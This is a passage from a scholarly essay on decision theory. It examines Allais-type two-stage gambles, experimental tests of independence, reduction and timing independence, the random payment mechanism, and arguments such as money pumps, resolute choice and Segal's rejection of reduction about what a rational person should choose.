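The students bid little more than half as much for the committed version as for the one where they chose after the first draw, although the chances and prizes were identical. Hey and Paradiso suggest that people dislike committing because they are unsure what they will want later, or because they like to put decisions off. Neither reason explains why the students bid so much more for the one-stage version, where they also had to decide before any draw.

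The size of the bids is another reason for caution. In the third set, the better option is worth £2.40 on average, yet students bid more than three times that for the version with the later choice. Some may have misunderstood the auction. Bids also measure something different from choices, as Hey and Paradiso point out. Timing independence requires only that a person pick the same option in both versions, and someone who dislikes the committed version can still do that.

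Nebout and Dubois (2014), in *When Allais meets Ulysses*, gave the same people several versions of the problem and checked each person's answers against dynamic consistency, consequentialism and reduction. The level of the probabilities affected whether people's answers satisfied reduction and dynamic consistency, and the size of the prizes affected whether they satisfied consequentialism.

More than a quarter of their subjects satisfied independence but broke two of the other principles. A person can switch from the safe option to the risky one between two trees and then switch back, and because the two switches cancel out, that person satisfies independence without respecting the principles behind it. But wavering can produce the same pattern. Someone who tossed a coin at each of the four trees would show it three times in eight, so the figure does not establish that a quarter of people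 have settled preferences of this kind.

The results also do not carry over easily from one kind of gamble to another. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, used accumulator gambles, designed to bring the hope and fear of real risk-taking into the laboratory. Their results conflicted with the standard principles but also cast doubt on how general earlier experimental effects were.

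### Paying for one task at random

The dispute affects the common practice of paying people for one randomly chosen task. Paying for every choice would let people offset one risk with another, or take more risks as their winnings grew. But random payment turns each choice into a two-stage gamble in which people commit to an option before the first draw decides whether that choice counts.

Suppose an experiment has four tasks and pays for one chosen at random. One task is Problem 3, and the other three happen to pay nothing. Taking the sure 3,000 then gives a 25% chance of 3,000, and taking the gamble gives a 20% chance of 4,000. Someone who multiplied out these chances would be answering Problem 4. If they shared the majority preferences of 1979, they would pick the gamble here but the sure 3,000 if Problem 3 were the only task, so the experimenter would record the wrong preference.

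*I Choose For You* (2026) defends its payment method partly by assuming that people isolate each task, citing Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper among its evidence. It also cites a theoretical result by Azrieli and colleagues that requires only monotonicity. Here, monotonicity means that if one task's outcome is replaced with something a person prefers, and the other tasks stay the same, the person prefers the new package as a whole. When the options are gambles, this condition applies to two-stage gambles, and the person in the example above violates it.

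Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer avoided random payment because an experimenter who uses it to test separability or timing independence has to assume something about those same principles to interpret the answers. Avoiding it requires many participants, and their 377 yielded 144 usable choices.

In practice the distortion is often small. Schmidt and Seidl describe an experiment by Jane Beattie and Graham Loomes (1997) that compared imaginary payment, random payment and payment for every choice. Under each scheme, 85% to 88% of people took the safe option when it was certain, and 45% to 54% took the riskier one when both chances were low. Ruiz Martos (2017), in *Random Lottery Incentive Mechanism in Dynamic Choice Experiments*, ran a close variant of the 1998 experiment with random payment and concluded that researchers may use the scheme even to test these principles.

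Other experiments do find distortions. Schmidt and Seidl list work by James Cox and colleagues and by Glenn Harrison and Todd Swarthout, published between 2012 and 2014. *Temptation* adds a 2019 experiment by David Freeman, Yoram Halevy and Terri Kneeland, who found that people chose differently between two options when the pair was part of a list than when it stood alone. If every row of a list offers a safe option, a person can guarantee a payment by taking the safe option in every row, whichever one the experimenter draws. Taking a risk in even one row gives up that guarantee, so someone who values certainty highly has a reason to treat the list as a single decision.

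Freeman and Guy Mayraz found in 2019 that the way tasks were presented had the largest influence on whether people isolated their choices. In an experiment by Alexander Brown and Paul Healy (2018), showing each decision separately was enough to make random payment work as intended.

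## What a rational person should choose

The majority answers of 1979 conflict with expected utility theory, but theorists disagree about whether a rational person has to follow it. Anyone who takes the sure 3,000 in the basic choice and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the one-stage gamble must switch from the 3,000 option to the 4,000 option somewhere between those two decision trees. The positions differ on where a person may switch. The table gives the prize of the option chosen in each tree.

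| Position | Basic choice | Choosing after | Committing first | One-stage gamble | Principle given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savage, Raiffa and Hammond | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | None |
| Machina and McClennen | 3,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | Separability |
| Reducing before the draw, choosing afresh after it | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | Timing independence |
| Segal | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | Reduction |

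Someone who gives up none of the principles could also choose the 4,000 option in every tree. Hardly anyone recommends giving up timing independence, but the best-known argument that breaking independence costs money targets people who do.

Logic alone doesn't favour any of these positions. Lapied and Toquebeuf (2007), in *Consistent Dynamice Choice and Non-Expected Utility Preferences*, report two results from the 1990s that together show that if a person accepts any two of the three principles, the third is equivalent to independence. (They call separability "consequentialism" and timing independence "dynamic consistency".) A person who rejects independence can therefore keep any two of the principles, and the choice depends on which one is easiest to give up.

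### The case for independence

Before Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, Savage and Raiffa had defended independence by recasting a problem that Allais published in 1953. In a dollar version of the problem, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second, and this combination violates independence.

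The statistician Leonard Savage at first gave those answers too. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he laid out both parts as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets. In each part, 89 tickets pay the same under either option, and the other 11 present the same choice in both parts. Savage decided that the 89 tickets should make no difference, reversed his second answer and called the original an error.

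Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes how the decision theorist Howard Raiffa added a timetable to Allais's problem in 1968. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball pays a fixed prize, and a white ball gives the player a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. The player announces a choice at 8:55, draws a ball at 9:00 and, if it is white, chooses at 9:05. Suppose someone thinks that the 9:05 choice should not depend on what an orange ball would have paid, and that the 8:55 choice should be the same as the 9:05 one. If they also accept reduction, they have to satisfy independence. If an orange ball pays $1 million, the player faces the first part of Allais's problem, and if it pays nothing, the second. The second version is a two-stage gamble like Problem 10, except that the chance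 of reaching the second stage is 11% instead of 25%.

The economist Peter Hammond extended this reasoning to decision trees in general. He started from the hypothesis that acts are valued by their consequences, which he called "almost unquestioned" (quoted in Levi 2012, *Consequentialism and sequential choice*). In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, Hammond (1988) based two strong requirements on this hypothesis. A person must choose consistently in every later part of a tree, and the choice must depend only on the available consequences, not on the tree's structure.

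Consistency in later parts of a tree amounts to separability. A person who ignores the tree's structure gives the same answer when only the timing of the choice or the number of draws differs. A person who meets both demands therefore satisfies all three principles, which together imply independence.

Hammond and his critics disagree about what counts as a consequence. His argument works if only the final prizes count. If living through a risk is part of what happens to a person, or if facing two draws differs from facing one, then the trees have different consequences and the argument no longer applies to them. But someone who may add anything to the consequences can excuse any pattern of choices, so critics need to explain why the addition matters to the person who makes it.

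### Paying to switch and switch back

Another way to defend independence is to show that people who break it can lose money for certain. *The Allais Paradox*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website Read the Sequences, makes the argument with fees of one penny. With the 1979 prizes and a fee of 1, it runs as follows:

1. A player holds the 3,000 option in the two-stage game. Before the first draw the player multiplies out the chances, prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, and pays 1 to switch.
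2. There is a 75% chance that the game ends at the first draw. The player has then lost 1.
3. Otherwise the player reaches the second stage, chooses afresh between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and pays another 1 to switch back.

The player is worse off than if they had done nothing, whatever the draw. The fees could also be much larger than 1. If we use the 1992 estimates and ignore the extra weight people give to losses, the player would pay up to about 130 for the first switch and about 730 for the second.

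A player who foresees the second switch can avoid the loss. They know they will take the 3,000 if they reach the second stage, so they keep that option and don't pay for a plan they won't carry out. Economists call this sophisticated choice. Before the draw, the player still prefers the 4,000 option, so they would pay someone to lock it in. They break timing independence but are not certain to lose money. The argument therefore applies only to people who don't foresee that they will change their minds.

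### Keeping to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed another solution, called resolute choice, in 1990. A resolute player pays 1 for the 4,000 option and then refuses to switch back, because the plan was best at the start. The player therefore pays only once and keeps the option they wanted.

Machina recommended the same behaviour in 1989 for a different reason. Machina argued that a risk a person has borne is used up but still relevant, so a player who survives the first draw still compares a 25% chance of 3,000 with a 20% chance of 4,000 and does not want to switch. Lotito treats the two models as substantially equivalent, but Machina's player wants the gamble at the second stage, while McClennen's player would take the sure 3,000 if the choice were new and has to act against that preference.

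Resolve is easiest to defend when a person has reason to distrust their later self. In an example from Hammond that Lotito retells, someone would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, but will want to continue once addicted. A person who doesn't foresee this becomes an addict, a sophisticated person never starts, and a resolute one starts and stops. The addiction causes the later preference in this example, but nothing comparable has happened to a player who survives the first draw. That player already preferred the sure 3,000 in the basic choice, so it is unclear why the earlier plan should overrule that preference.

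Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After the toss, she gives the treat to the winner and doesn't toss again, although the loser could point out that she preferred tossing to giving. She rightly takes into account that the loser has already had a chance.

Hammond's side can reply that the coin toss changed the consequences, because the loser has had a fair chance. If "a treat given after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "a treat given outright", the mother satisfies separability after all. The reply works less well for the gambler, because no one had a claim on the money that the first draw might have failed to pay. A defender of Machina therefore still has to explain what the surviving player gains by treating a sure 3,000 as a 25% chance of 3,000.

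Machina's rule also needs a point from which to start counting risks. If the 75% risk still counts because the player bore it a minute ago, then the risks they bore last year seem to count too. Everyone who faces Problem 3 has borne some earlier risk, so counting every past risk would make even this basic choice depend on the player's whole life. Starting the count when the game begins avoids this, but it requires a reason to treat the game as a natural boundary.

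Some philosophers think that the exploitation argument fails whichever reply to it is best. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that the argument's defenders face a dilemma. If people value certain patterns of chances for their own sake, then their switching may serve their ends and is not clearly irrational. If they value gambles only as a means to the prizes, they can avoid the costly switches without adopting the preferences of expected utility theory. The first half of this dilemma is less convincing than the second when the fees buy only a few minutes with a different plan, since both the sophisticated and the resolute player do avoid the sure loss.

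### When two draws replace one

The exploitation argument doesn't work at all against a person who shows the isolation effect. They choose the 3,000 whether they commit first or choose after the draw. If someone offers to switch them to the 4,000 option before the first draw, they refuse, and there is nothing to switch back from. To take their money, a trader has to change the description between trades:

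1. The player holds the 3,000 option in the two-stage game. The trader describes it as a 25% chance of 3,000 and offers a 20% chance of 4,000 instead, for a fee of 1. The player accepts.
2. The trader describes the 20% chance as a 25% chance of reaching an 80% chance of 4,000. For another fee of 1, the trader offers to replace the second stage with a sure 3,000. The player accepts.

The player now holds the original gamble and is 2 poorer before any draw has taken place. The trader can then repeat the trades. Foreseeing the second trade would protect the player, but only the wording changes between trades, so the player has no change of circumstances to foresee. In 1981, 104 of 205 people answered the two versions differently. They would be open to such trades in one direction or the other, provided that their answers reflected settled preferences and that they accepted both descriptions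 as accurate.

A person can reject the redescription. Segal's *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (1990) showed that compound independence without reduction is compatible with any preferences over one-stage gambles. Someone who drops reduction can therefore give all the majority answers of 1979 and still rank every gamble consistently. They pay for the first trade, but the cycle stops when the trader tries to replace one draw with two. They refuse because, by the 1992 estimates, the replacement would lower the value of their gamble from about 870 to about 560.

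The second exploitation argument therefore succeeds only if the two descriptions refer to the same gamble. They can clearly refer to different gambles when time passes between the draws. A person who learns in January that they have missed a prize can plan the rest of the year, and someone else may hate the months of waiting. These reasons for telling the gambles apart don't apply in Problem 10, because the player has already committed, the second draw can follow within seconds, and nothing they learn from the first draw can change their choice. The only remaining reason is a dislike of staged draws themselves.

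Such a dislike is coherent, but it would have to be about twice as strong as the one Abdellaoui and colleagues measured to justify both majority answers. Probably few people who saw the multiplication would insist on so large a difference, and anyone who wouldn't insist on it has no defence against the trader.

Dropping reduction doesn't let people depart from expected utility theory in every stage of a gamble. For gambles with unknown probabilities, Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker (1998) showed that a person who keeps the other principles and applies one popular rival theory throughout can depart from expected utility only in the last stage. Paolo Ghirardato (2002) found that no departures were possible in any stage. Lapied and Toquebeuf attribute the difference to Ghirardato's assumption, a version of reduction, that people do not care how the uncertainty is resolved over time.

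Allais's own problem also relies implicitly on reduction. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, points out that the gambles must be rewritten in two stages before the problem conflicts with independence in particular, and that people may be unable or unwilling to treat the two forms as the same. Allais never mentioned reduction, but he apparently accepted it, since he described some people with these preferences as familiar with the probability calculus.

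### Tversky and Kahneman's ranking

Tversky and Kahneman ranked the principles behind expected utility theory in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. They ranked independence, which they called cancellation, lowest because many theorists had already rejected it. The main argument for it is that only one event will occur, so a person can reasonably compare the options event by event. Transitivity, which forbids preferences that run in a circle, ranked above it. Dominance and invariance ranked highest. Dominance requires a person to choose an option that is better in one event and at least as good in all the others.

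Kahneman and Tversky considered dominance and invariance essential to any theory of rational choice. Because people violate both, they concluded that no theory can be both an adequate standard for choices and an accurate description of them. On this view, theorists who weaken independence to fit Allais's problem can't produce a theory that is both, because they would also have to weaken invariance, and could then no longer claim to describe rational people.

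The two-stage gamble supports this conclusion less firmly than Tversky and Kahneman's other examples do. Their definition of invariance covers two descriptions that a person would, on reflection, regard as the same problem, so someone who rejects reduction even on reflection doesn't violate invariance. This objection doesn't apply to a study of lung cancer treatments. Of the 217 people who read how many patients survived each treatment, 18% preferred radiation to surgery, compared with 44% of the 336 who read how many died. Anyone would recognize on reflection that 90 survivors out of 100 means 10 deaths out of 100, so the general conclusion stands even if Segal is right about two-stage gambles.

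Tversky and Kahneman also used the two-stage gamble to argue against theories that drop independence. People obey independence in the two-stage game, where they can easily see that the first draw affects both options equally, but break it in the one-stage gamble, where this is hard to see. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that "Savage and Raiffa were right" about problems in which the principle is transparent. In their view, a theory that simply discards independence cannot distinguish the problems where people obey it from those where they don't.

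This is correct for theories that attach a single value to each set of final prizes and probabilities, such as Machina's (1982). Such a theory must predict the same choice in Problems 4 and 10. Segal's 1990 theory avoids the objection because it replaces reduction and keeps compound independence. But it cannot explain the effect of changes in wording that add no second stage, such as the merging of colours in Tversky and Kahneman's marble lotteries.

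Their objection is about how people choose, and it shows less about how they should choose. Someone who forgets the first draw satisfies independence without having thought about it, so the answers to Problem 10 are weak evidence that people endorse the principle. The two-stage description makes the shared draw obvious, but the player has to work out the overall chances of 25% and 20%. The one-stage description gives those chances but hides the shared draw. Calling only the two-stage description transparent therefore assumes that the shared draw should guide the choice, which Machina disputes.

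### Which answer to give up

A person who gave both majority answers and agrees that the two versions describe the same gamble has to change at least one answer, but invariance doesn't determine which. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman contrasted this case with their pair of choices about gains and losses, where anyone who sees the totals knows which combination is better. For the two-stage and one-stage versions, they wrote, "it is not obvious which preferences should be abandoned".

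Savage's example suggests giving up the risky answer to the one-stage gamble. But a person could equally give up the safe answer to the two-stage game, because the $30 was never certain. Expected utility theory allows either, depending on how much the person values $30 relative to $45. The natural way to find that out is to offer them a choice between gambles, but the basic choice and the one-stage gamble give opposite results.

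Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people could ask how they will feel about each outcome instead of what they want now. A player might predict, for instance, that the pain of losing at the second stage after turning down a sure $30 would outweigh the chance of an extra $15. But the same problem may arise with feelings, since, as they acknowledged, the description can affect those too. For example, the same player might shrug off losing a one-stage lottery with a 20% chance of winning.

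Allais would have looked to the judgement of rational people to decide what one should choose. Mongin argues from the records of a 1952 conference in Paris that Allais meant his problem as an argument about how "the rational man" chooses, although economists usually treat it as an experiment that refuted expected utility theory. Allais also wrote of an "experimental definition of rationality". Mongin develops this into a proposal that experimenters record people's reasons as well as their choices, use the reasons to identify a group of rational subjects, and give weight to the rules this group endorses. A few of Allais's followers tried something similar in the 1970s. The results depend heavily on how experimenters pick the group, because if they admit only people who accept independence, the group will endorse it.

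Applying the method to the two-stage gamble would mean showing people both versions side by side and asking which answer they want to keep. They may not be able to decide. Tversky and Kahneman discussed a different problem with people who had answered both its versions, one about saving 200 of 600 lives and the other about letting 400 die. Many still wanted to avoid the risk in the first version and take it in the second, even though they also wanted their answers to be consistent.
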